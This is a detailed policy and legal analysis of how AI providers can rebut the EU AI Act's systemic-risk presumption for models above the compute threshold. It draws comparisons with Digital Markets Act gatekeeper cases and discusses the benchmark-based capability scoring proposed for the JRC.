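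A provider can challenge a rejection before the General Court, the EU court that hears such cases first. It normally has two months to do so under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The rejection stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The judges interpret the Act, including terms such as "systemic risk", without deferring to the Commission. They usually defer more on complex technical questions, such as whether one model matches another, and look mainly for factual mistakes, poor reasoning and manifest errors of assessment. If the provider wins, the court annuls the rejection and the Commission has to decide again. The court can change a decision itself only when reviewing fines, under Article 101 of the Act.

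If the Commission does not decide, the Treaty allows the provider to formally call on it to act. If the Commission then takes no position within two months, the provider can go to court over the failure.

### What a decision changes

Sending arguments does not suspend the duties, so a provider that turns out to be right may still have to comply for months. An early acceptance could spare it the added duties altogether, because the provider should notify before pre-training starts and, according to the European Commission's FAQ, the added duties apply only once the model meets the compute threshold, which comes later.

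The length of this interval depends on the size of the run. If pre-training lasts 90 days and uses compute at a steady rate, a run that ends at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP crosses the threshold on about day 82. A run that ends at 3.8 × 10^25, the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, crosses it on about day 24. The Commission therefore has the most time to decide on the models closest to the threshold, which also tend to have the best chance of a successful rebuttal. The guidelines are less clear on the starting date, because they include all of pre-training in the lifecycle over which a provider must manage risks. If the decision takes a year, the provider will probably have done most of its evaluation and security work already.

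After an acceptance, the European Commission will require the provider to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if the provider learns that they will, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then change the acceptance to a rejection. For example, a provider that forecast weak programming scores would have to report a later round of training that raised them to the level of the leading models. Even if the facts stay the same, the Commission can designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria.

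### Models that fall behind

The Commission can reopen its acceptance of a provider's arguments when a model improves, but the Act has no matching procedure for a model that falls behind. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission in August 2025 of a model above the threshold. The model matches the best of that month, so the provider has no arguments to send. By 2027 the model is far behind, and it probably no longer has high-impact capabilities because the required level has risen. But its training compute is still above 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption continues, and the provider's opportunity to contest it was at notification in 2025.

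Article 52(5) lets a provider request a reassessment only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). A model classified because of the presumption does not qualify, and on this wording neither does a model that the Commission designated under Article 52(1) because the provider failed to notify. The provider of a designated model below the threshold can therefore request a reassessment after six months, but the provider of an outdated model above it cannot.

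Releasing a new version of a model does not change its status, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A new pre-training run would produce a new model, for which the provider could present arguments again, but the old model's status would remain unchanged.

The provider could stop complying, on the grounds that its model no longer has the capabilities the class requires. This would be risky, because the presumption would still count against it if the Commission tried to impose a fine. Asking the Commission to reconsider would be safer. Nothing in Article 52 forbids such a request, and the duty in Article 52(6) to keep the list of systemic-risk models up to date suggests that models can leave it. In EU law generally, substantial new facts can oblige an institution to re-examine a final decision. That may help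 a provider whose arguments the Commission rejected, but a provider that never sent any has no decision to reopen. The Commission could resolve this by agreeing in revised guidelines to consider late arguments.

Providers of some older models are in a better position to rebut the presumption. Those that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, which appears to include the duty to notify. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. If Meta waited until summer 2027 to notify, the European Commission would compare a three-year-old model with the best of 2027, and a rebuttal should be easy. For models that were trained or in training on 2 August 2025 but not yet on the market, the Commission expected notification within two weeks, so the time for presenting arguments about them ended in mid-August 2025.

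Hacker and colleagues have the opposite concern, that new models push older ones out of the class even though the older models' risks and uses have not changed. They call this a "moving target problem", and add that if progress levels off, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. The lack of an exit procedure makes the first problem less serious, because an older model with many users stays in the class. But an obsolete model with hardly any users stays in it too. If its parameters were published, the provider's duties may have no clear end, since the provider cannot take back copies others have downloaded.

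### No public cases so far

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a provider filing a rebuttal or of the Commission accepting or rejecting one. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, but the AI Office seems to have a working view of which models belong on it. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the August 2026 requests for information included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

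Providers may have filed rebuttals that the public does not know about. Notifications are confidential, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. If the Commission accepted a rebuttal, the model would simply be absent from the list of models with systemic risk, as would a model that never reached the threshold. Some disputes may also end before a provider files anything, since the AI Office encourages informal contact with providers during training.

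## How the same test has worked under the Digital Markets Act

AI providers have no public decisions to learn from, but large online platforms have been contesting a similar presumption under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, since 2023. At least seven of their services exceeded the DMA's numerical thresholds but avoided its duties. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption and went to court.

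### The presumption for large platforms

The DMA imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 3(1) sets three requirements, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). The company must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide a service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users, and hold an entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future. Article 3(2) presumes that a company meets these requirements if it reaches the following thresholds:

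- for impact, an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service available in at least three member states
- for the gateway, at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- for durability, those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

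Under Article 3(5), a company that reaches all the thresholds can still present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it "exceptionally" does not meet the requirements. Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses the same expressions, but the procedures differ in several ways.

| | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | User numbers, with turnover or market value | Training compute |
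| Grounds for an exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The specific characteristics of the model |
| Source of the "manifestly" test | Article 3(5) itself | The 2025 guidelines |
| Possible next step | A market investigation, with a target of five months | No separate stage |
| Duties during the dispute | None for the disputed service; they begin six months after designation | The full duties, once the model meets the condition |

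The European Commission uses the "manifestly" test in the DMA to decide whether a case needs a closer look, whereas under the AI Act guidelines it uses the same test to decide the case itself. Under the DMA, the Commission can reject a company's arguments at once if they do not manifestly call the presumption into question. If they do, it can open a market investigation and question competitors and customers before it decides.

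### Services that escaped designation

On 5 September 2023 the Commission accepted the arguments that Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three had enough users to trigger the presumption. Samsung had no other service in the class, so it did not become a gatekeeper. The Commission's announcement gave no details of the companies' evidence. These three decisions are the closest parallels to a rebuttal under the AI Act, because the Commission made them in about two months, without the second stage of a market investigation.

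On the same day, the Commission opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing, browser Edge and advertising service Microsoft Advertising. In February 2024 it decided not to designate any of the four. It announced the results together, after consulting "relevant stakeholders", in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft's and Apple's services*. The fullest public account of the evidence concerns Edge, because the Norwegian browser company Opera challenged that decision in court.

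Microsoft mainly argued that few people used Edge compared with its rivals. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case as court cites 5.8% browser usage* (2026) reports that in December 2022 Edge accounted for 5.8% of web page views in Europe, against 59% for Google's Chrome and 22% for Apple's Safari. Edge still had many end users in absolute terms, but the General Court held that this number does not take precedence over other considerations.

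Opera replied that Edge mattered more on personal computers. Edge had 20% to 30% of browsing time on Windows machines, about half of Chrome's share. The court refused to judge Edge by its use on one type of device, because the DMA defines web browsers without distinguishing between devices.

The Commission also relied on Edge's lack of its own engine for displaying web pages. Edge uses Blink, which the Chromium project manages. Microsoft can propose changes to Blink, but a Chromium administrator has to approve them. The court considered that this limited Microsoft's control over its browser.

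Opera's strongest point was that Microsoft installs Edge on every Windows computer and uses Windows to promote it. The court accepted this but looked at how much Microsoft gained from it, and found that Edge remained well behind Chrome even on Windows. The Commission's investigation supported that finding, since fewer than a third of the business users and other participants who answered its questions called Edge important or crucial. The court dismissed Opera's challenge in full on 2 September 2026.

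### ByteDance's failed rebuttal

TikTok had 125 million monthly end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued against the presumption. The Commission rejected its arguments on 5 September without a market investigation.

ByteDance presented TikTok as a challenger to established companies. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *TikTok raises the ante before the General Court* (2023), it pointed out that it had launched its services for businesses in Europe only in 2021 and had recently entered digital advertising. It also argued that its EU turnover was far below €7.5 billion, so it met the threshold for impact only through its worldwide market value.

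The General Court dismissed ByteDance's action on 17 July 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling said that TikTok had quickly consolidated and even strengthened its position after competitors launched Reels and Shorts. TikTok soon had half as many EU users as Facebook or Instagram. By 2023 it was no longer a challenger, though it may have been one when it launched in 2018.

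The turnover argument came closer to succeeding. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's little piece of heaven* explains that the court held that low turnover can help show that a company has only a limited presence in the EU, even if its market value meets the threshold. The Commission had been wrong to treat turnover as irrelevant, but the mistake did not affect the result because ByteDance's evidence was too weak to rebut the presumption.

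Edge had about a tenth of Chrome's page views, while TikTok had about half the users of the largest social networks. Because one figure compares page views and the other compares users, the two cases do not produce a numerical rule. They do show that a platform can be well behind the leader and still be an important gateway.

### How convincing the arguments must be

The General Court required ByteDance to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments called the presumptions into question. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance argued that the lower court had in effect made it prove that TikTok was not dominant, when it should have needed only enough evidence to justify a market investigation. The Commission's lawyers replied that the company seeking to escape designation should bear the burden.

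On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it dismiss the points of the appeal on which it had asked for an opinion. Biondi would keep the General Court's standard and describes adequate arguments as "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Under this standard, a company must do more than raise doubts but need not reach near certainty. The opinion does not bind the court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The competition lawyer Schrepel (2026) analyses the opinion in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*.

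If this standard were applied to AI models, a provider's arguments could fail because its evidence was incomplete. For example, a provider might report weak scores in mathematics and general knowledge but leave out programming, at which its model might be very good. The Commission could reject the arguments for this easily identifiable weakness without disputing any of the scores.

The DMA cases may not determine how strict the AI Act's test is. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU competition judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling, so the courts have little other case law to draw on. A provider could also argue for a milder test because Article 52 of the AI Act lacks the word "manifestly". The Commission could reply that Article 52(2) requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, which seems at least as demanding.

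### iPadOS and the route below the thresholds

The reverse happened with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. It did not meet all the thresholds, but the Commission designated it on 29 April 2024 after an investigation under Article 3(8), which allows designation on qualitative grounds. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users. Its number of end users was just below the threshold, and the Commission expected it to rise. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in, end users because Apple's other products discouraged them from switching, and app developers because the customer base was too large and attractive to ignore.

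For a designation under Article 3(8), the Commission considers factors such as network effects, advantages from data, and the difficulty of switching to another service. Opera wanted the Commission to consider the same factors when assessing Microsoft's arguments about Edge. The General Court rejected this, PPC Land reports, because lawmakers had deliberately set different criteria for the two assessments. The Commission's 2020 proposal had used the same criteria for both.

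The AI Act also has two routes, with a separate list of criteria for designation in Annex XIII. If the courts treated them the same way, the Commission could not reject a provider's arguments about weak capabilities just because the model had many users. It would have to accept the arguments and then consider designating the model. The provider would be free of the added duties in the meantime.

### How closely the courts check the Commission

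The General Court has examined the Commission's reasoning in detail. In the Edge case, it compared usage figures from several sources and considered three ways Microsoft might have departed from Blink. On 3 June 2026, the court annulled the Commission's designation of Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods. Meta had limited the number of listings per user in July 2023, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. According to Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*, the Commission had not analysed concretely what this change meant.

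An AI provider's best chance in court may therefore be to show that the Commission overlooked a specific fact. For instance, if a provider explained that its model could not use external tools, but the Commission relied on scores that similar models achieved with tools, a court could annul the rejection for poor reasoning. The overlooked fact would have to matter to the outcome, since ByteDance lost even though the Commission had made mistakes.

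The provider also needs a legally binding decision to challenge. In July 2026 the General Court declared Apple's complaint about iMessage inadmissible. The Commission had classified iMessage as a type of service that the DMA covers but had not designated it, and JURIST's *EU General Court upholds Apple's gatekeeper designation under Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that the classification alone had no binding legal effects. By the same logic, a provider probably could not sue over an informal remark by the AI Office that its model looked like one of the most advanced. A formal rejection of the provider's arguments is different because it denies the provider a release from its duties.

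Competitors can sometimes challenge a successful rebuttal. Opera was allowed to sue because designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users a list of other browsers, on which Opera would probably have appeared. AI companies would find it harder to show such a direct interest, because the duties for systemic-risk models do not send customers to rival providers. The Commission also need not publish its acceptance of a provider's arguments, so a mistaken acceptance may never reach a court.

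Court cases are slow compared with the development of AI models. ByteDance got a judgment about eight months after it sued, but only under an expedited procedure, and its appeal was still before the Court of Justice three years after the designation. Opera waited more than two years for a judgment. ByteDance asked the court to suspend its designation while the case was pending, and the court refused in February 2024. An AI provider in the same position might have to meet the full duties until its model was obsolete, and winning the case would then have little practical value.

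### Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences between the two laws favour AI providers. Under the DMA, a company has to show that its service is not an important gateway, and being smaller than the leader may not be enough. TikTok was clearly behind Facebook and still became subject to the DMA. Under the AI Act, a provider can meet the legal test by proving that its model is clearly behind the most advanced ones.

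Most of the other differences favour the Commission. Biondi thinks that if a company's arguments meet the DMA test, the Commission *must* open a market investigation before it can reject them. The AI Act has no such stage, so the Commission should accept arguments that meet the same test straight away. This makes the initial assessment more important, and the Commission may be reluctant to accept arguments that it has been unable to investigate.

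In the investigation, the Commission also gathered evidence that Microsoft did not have, by asking competitors, website owners and software developers how important Edge was to them. The General Court held that the Commission must conduct such investigations diligently and impartially, and consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably obtain. That duty comes from Article 41 of the Charter, which also protects AI providers. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission should consider published tests of its model even if they were not in the notification. But the court was ruling on a market investigation, and it might expect less of the Commission where the law does not provide for one.

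The timing of evidence could become a serious problem for AI providers. In Biondi's view, a company must send all its evidence with its notification under the DMA and cannot add more later. A platform can manage this because it already has three years of user figures when it notifies, but an AI provider often has to notify before training starts. If the courts read Article 52(2) in the same way, the provider could not support its forecasts with test results, even if they became available before the Commission decided.

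A platform can also lose its DMA designation when its user numbers fall. The Commission dropped Marketplace's designation in 2025 because the service no longer had enough users, and RTÉ therefore called the 2026 judgment "largely academic". An AI model cannot lose its systemic-risk classification this way, because its training compute never falls.

The two laws also require different kinds of proof. A platform knows its own turnover and user numbers, and outside companies can measure how much people use its competitors. For Edge, the Commission used page-view statistics from the web analytics company StatCounter, which cover all the main browsers, and checked them against other sources. To rebut the AI Act's presumption, a provider has to compare its model's capabilities with those of other companies' models, and cannot rely on another count like training compute.

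## Testing whether a model is among the most advanced

To compare its model with other companies' models, a provider needs a scale on which they all have scores. The AI Act mentions "indicators and benchmarks" but names none, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted any. The scientific panel, whose members took office in June 2026, was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations that November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

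The most detailed proposal is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the JRC in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' work on compute. Testers run a model on several benchmarks, combine the results into one score, and compare it with the score of a reference model, which is the weakest model that still counts as among the most advanced. The study does not state the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

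### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that the field already accepts, for instance because more than 100 papers cite them or because leading developers use them to compare models. Each benchmark should test general abilities or a skill that the others miss. If providers are to test their own models, they need access to all the questions, and a run should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than about three days. The best models must also still have room to improve on the benchmark.

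| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects, with ten answer options per question | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search | 3.27 |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest problems from a collection of school competition mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |
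| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Fixing faults in real software | Not included |
| MLE-bench (subset) | Machine-learning engineering | Not included |

The last two measure how well a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. They are expensive to run, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using only 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. This makes the result less precise, and a model that would solve half of all such tasks could score anywhere from about 36% to 64% by chance.

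None of the six benchmarks tests pictures or sound. An image generator could not take most of them, so its provider would need a different kind of comparison.

### Combining the scores

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. If each model is a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores, the points form a long, narrow cloud, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret a model's position along this direction as its general capability.

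The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out the mean and the spread of all the models' scores on each benchmark.
2. Subtract the mean from each score and divide by the spread, so that an easy benchmark and a hard one are on the same scale.
3. Find the direction of greatest variation, which gives each benchmark a coefficient.
4. Multiply each of a model's rescaled scores by its coefficient and add the results.

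Once the means, spreads and coefficients are fixed, the four steps reduce to one formula, with the benchmark scores written as fractions:

Score = 2.60K + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

K stands for the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G for GPQA-diamond, M for MATH level 5 and H for HumanEval.

The constant puts the average model in the sample at zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' scores on it are closest together, so each point counts for more. After rescaling, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%.

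A single score leaves out some of the differences between models. In the sample of 33 models, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The Act doesn't say whether a model must match the best in every field or only in one, so using this method means taking a position on that question. The method uses the average, so a model that led the world in programming could still fall short because of weak scores elsewhere.

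Even two benchmarks in the same field can rank models differently. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compares Inkling 2 Small with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium setting. Inkling scored 25% and Sonnet 11% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 13% and Sonnet 30%. Whoever picks the benchmarks can therefore influence which model comes out ahead.

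### A worked example

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages and stop once a model is clearly too weak. The percentages are only illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities.
2. The same applies to a model that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5.
3. A model that passes both stages takes the remaining benchmarks, and testers compute its overall score.

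The wording of the second stage leaves unclear whether one low score ends the test. If it does, the stages and the formula can give conflicting results. A model with 80% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond, 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval would be eliminated at the second stage, although its overall score would be 2.21, more than twice that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o is the reference model in the study's example, with a score of 0.99. Suppose a provider's model scores 68% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond, 48% on MATH level 5 and 85% on HumanEval. It passes the first two stages, and its overall score is:

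2.60 × 0.68 + 3.27 × 0.42 + 2.30 × 0.48 + 1.98 × 0.85 − 5.25 = 0.68

The model's total is below the threshold, which supports the provider's rebuttal. If the model had scored 52% on GPQA-diamond instead of 42%, its total would be 1.01 and it would count as one of the most advanced.

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so ten percentage points is about 20 questions. The standard error of a 42% score is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 198), or about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 49%. Across that range, the overall score varies from about 0.45 to 0.90. Luck with the GPQA questions alone is therefore unlikely to explain a ten-point difference or to put this model above the threshold. The study's procedure averages three runs, which evens out random variation in a model's answers but does not make up for the small number of questions.

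For models closer to the cutoff, a few benchmark answers can change the result. Mistral Large scored 0.94 in the study, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

The choice of weights can also decide a close case. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler formula, a plain average of the four benchmarks, which they think loses very little accuracy. On that average, GPT-4o scores 63.8% and the hypothetical model 60.8%. Ten more points on GPQA-diamond would raise the model to 63.3%, still below GPT-4o, whereas the weighted formula would put it above GPT-4o.

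### Differences between testers

Test conditions can matter more than sampling error. GPT-4o scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond in the JRC study, but *GPQA Diamond*, from another testing company, Vals AI, lists 50.3% for one version of GPT-4o and 53.8% for a later one. The larger difference is 9.9 points, close to the ten points that changed the result for the hypothetical model.

Part of the difference may come from comparing different versions, but scores also differ where both tables name the same version. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large scored 41.9% in the study and 47.7% at Vals AI. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher in the study (53.5%) than at Vals AI (46.0%). A provider that tests its own model but takes the reference model's score from someone else's table may be measuring the difference between two test setups.

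Such gaps do not always occur. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with those from its standardised runs, most were close. A provider rebutting the presumption would be safest running both models with the same prompts, tools and limits on answer length. For this reason, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator publish exact instructions, or even the software.

The settings also have to specify whether reasoning is on. Vals AI measured Grok 4 Fast at 62.1% on GPQA-diamond with reasoning off and 85.4% with it on. That difference alone amounts to 0.76 in the formula.

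### What the 33 models show

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four benchmarks themselves on models available in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 3.11, and nine models scored at least as high as GPT-4o.

Two results show that a model trained with more compute can score lower than one trained with less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 0.52, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 1.11. With GPT-4o as the reference, Meta would have had good evidence for a rebuttal, and Alibaba's model would have counted as one of the most advanced despite falling below the compute threshold.

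The data are too rough to decide a real case, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. This implausible score may be one of the few missing values that the researchers estimated statistically. Errors like these affect other models too, because the weights depend on the whole table.

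The study's annex tests how much the ranking changes when the data change. It uses Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
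| Two of the four benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed (average of 100 draws) | 0.81 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. The overall ranking is stable. A tau of 0.91 means that only about 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order.

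However, a provider cares whether its model is above or below the line. Random errors of 5 points on each benchmark move a model's overall score by about 0.26 (one standard deviation). Four models in the table (Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro) are within that distance of GPT-4o, so these errors could change their classification even though the ranking hardly changed.

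### Choosing the reference model

The statistics rank the models but cannot determine how many of them are "the most advanced". Hobbhahn and colleagues say the enforcement authority should decide that on legal, policy and risk grounds. They picked GPT-4o arbitrarily for their example, but thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice for July 2025.

The choice can decide a case by itself. Applied to the study's own table, four possible reference models give these results:

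| Reference model | Its score | Models at or above it | Companies with such a model | Hypothetical model (0.68) | With ten more GPQA points (1.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | 1 | Below | Below |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 | 4 | Below | Below |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | 5 | Below | Above |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 13 | 8 | Above | Above |

One guide is the number of companies the rules were meant to cover. In a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, drafters of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties for systemic-risk models. In this sample, using GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B as the cutoff fits that assumption, while using o1-preview would leave only OpenAI in the class. The assumption has no legal force, though, and the Act's definition refers to capabilities,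 not to a number of companies.

Another approach is to look for a natural gap in the scores. GPT-4o is a poor place to draw the line because Mistral Large is only 0.05 below it. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is 0.44, so a line drawn there would be much less sensitive to small errors. But the next release could close that gap.

Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months, but even that may be too slow. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match earlier scores of the leading proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, both less than six months. If the Commission set its reference at the level of the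 leading models and kept it for six months, an open-weight model could reach it before the next update, by which time the leading models would have improved.

A fixed reference would give a provider some certainty, since it would know in advance what score to compare its own with. But the reference would gradually fall behind the best models. The European Commission makes its comparison as of the date of notification, so a provider that relied on a five-month-old reference could find that the score for comparison had since risen.

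### Saturated benchmarks

The worked example is already out of date because the best models now answer almost every question correctly. By September 2026, when Vals AI stopped running GPQA-diamond on new models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.5%, and 26 models had scored at least 90%. The first and 26th models were only about ten questions apart. At this level the standard error is nearly 2 points, so the test can no longer show which of these models is better.

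GPQA-diamond might still qualify under the study's rule. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, and here the top three were between 4.5 and 5.3 points short of 100%. However, some questions may have no answer, or a wrong one in the key. The regulator could allow for this by lowering the maximum. At 95.5%, all three models would be within a point of it, and the benchmark would count as saturated.

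The other three benchmarks have similar problems. Vals AI's *MATH 500* records a top score of 96.4% on 500 problems from the same collection as MATH level 5, and the company has retired that test too. MATH level 5 has more questions (1,324, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*), but that does not help once the best models can solve nearly all of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists MMLU-Pro as a "legacy" test. Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought in 2025 that HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models.

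Small open-weight models now score far higher on GPQA-diamond than the study's reference model did. Vals AI measured OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B at 68.9% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B at 88.9%. Of the 138 models in Vals AI's table, 131 pass the 40% stage. Qwen 3.8 27B's GPQA score is high enough that it would match GPT-4o overall even if it barely passed the other stages and scored 31% on HumanEval.

A model with 27 billion parameters would need more than 60 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold. If the Commission used the 2025 example unchanged, it could count models well below the threshold as among the most advanced, and hardly any provider above the threshold could rebut the presumption.

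Newer tests again show large differences between the models. Inkling Small and Gemini 3.8 Flash look fairly close on GPQA-diamond, where Vals AI put them at 83.6% and 94.4%. On the current index from Artificial Analysis, they score about 13 and 31. Artificial Analysis reported in December 2026 that MiniCPM5-15B, an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters, scores 11.

This index combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. It would not meet all of the study's criteria, because Artificial Analysis keeps five of the tests private, and these make up 60% of the score. Private questions are harder for developers to train on, but providers cannot run them themselves. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could solve this by hosting hidden questions and having providers connect their models to them.

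Replacing benchmarks also makes models harder to compare, because old and new models may not have taken the same tests. A scale that covers many benchmarks can help. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests behind its capabilities index, from GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5 to much harder ones, and the index has scores for 264 models. If the tests overlap enough, such a scale can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, but it cannot determine where the most advanced group begins.

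### Forecasting scores before training

The European Commission accepts forecasts from providers that notify before pre-training but sets no limit on their error.

The most reliable forecasts concern a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as training compute (C) grows, roughly according to a power law:

Loss ≈ E + A × C^(−b)

Here E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Developers estimate all three constants from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much compute reduces the rest of the loss by about 11%.

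Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the prediction of capabilities from scaling laws as "still elusive" and cite 2024 work by Rylan Schaeffer and others. On a multiple-choice test, a model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one. A small model might give the correct answer a probability of 30% and the leading wrong answer 32%. If a larger model raises these to 35% and 37%, it still gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss does not measure.

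Forecasting the combined score may work better than forecasting each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues build on research by Yangjun Ruan and others, who found that a general capability score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. For example, a developer's earlier models might score −1.05 at 10^23 FLOP and −0.20 at 10^24, a gain of 0.85 from a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should score about 0.72, well below GPT-4o's 0.99. But two or three small models are not enough to rule out a gain of 1.15 for the next tenfold increase, which would bring the model's score to 1.04, above GPT-4o's.

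Errors in the same direction also add up. The four weights in the formula total 10.15, so if each benchmark forecast is 3 percentage points too low, the overall score is about 0.30 too low. That is nearly the full difference between the hypothetical model's score and GPT-4o's.

Changes in method can cause larger errors than these. If a developer fits its curve to models without reasoning and then trains the new model to reason, its forecast could be off by as much as 23 points, the gap between Grok 4 Fast's reasoning and non-reasoning modes on GPQA-diamond. The forecast would be reliable only if the developer had also given its small models the later training it planned for the new one.

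A provider can make its forecast more convincing by giving a range and showing how well the same method would have predicted the performance of its previous models. If the top of the range is still clearly below the reference model's performance, the uncertainty matters little. A provider whose range includes the reference model's performance would struggle to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and might do better to plan to meet the full duties.

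### Evidence that a capable model presents no systemic risk

General benchmarks do not help a provider that has to argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though it is as capable as the leading models. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), also written for the JRC, considers tests for particular harms. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous.

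Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that would consider both general capabilities and harmful tendencies found in safety tests when classifying models. In the first tier of testing, all general-purpose models would take a cheap set of capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. In the second, models that exceeded a minimum level of capability, or that were meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would take more expensive tests for particular risks. The proposal is mainly a way to find dangerous models, but a provider could try to use second-tier results to show that its capable model is harmless.

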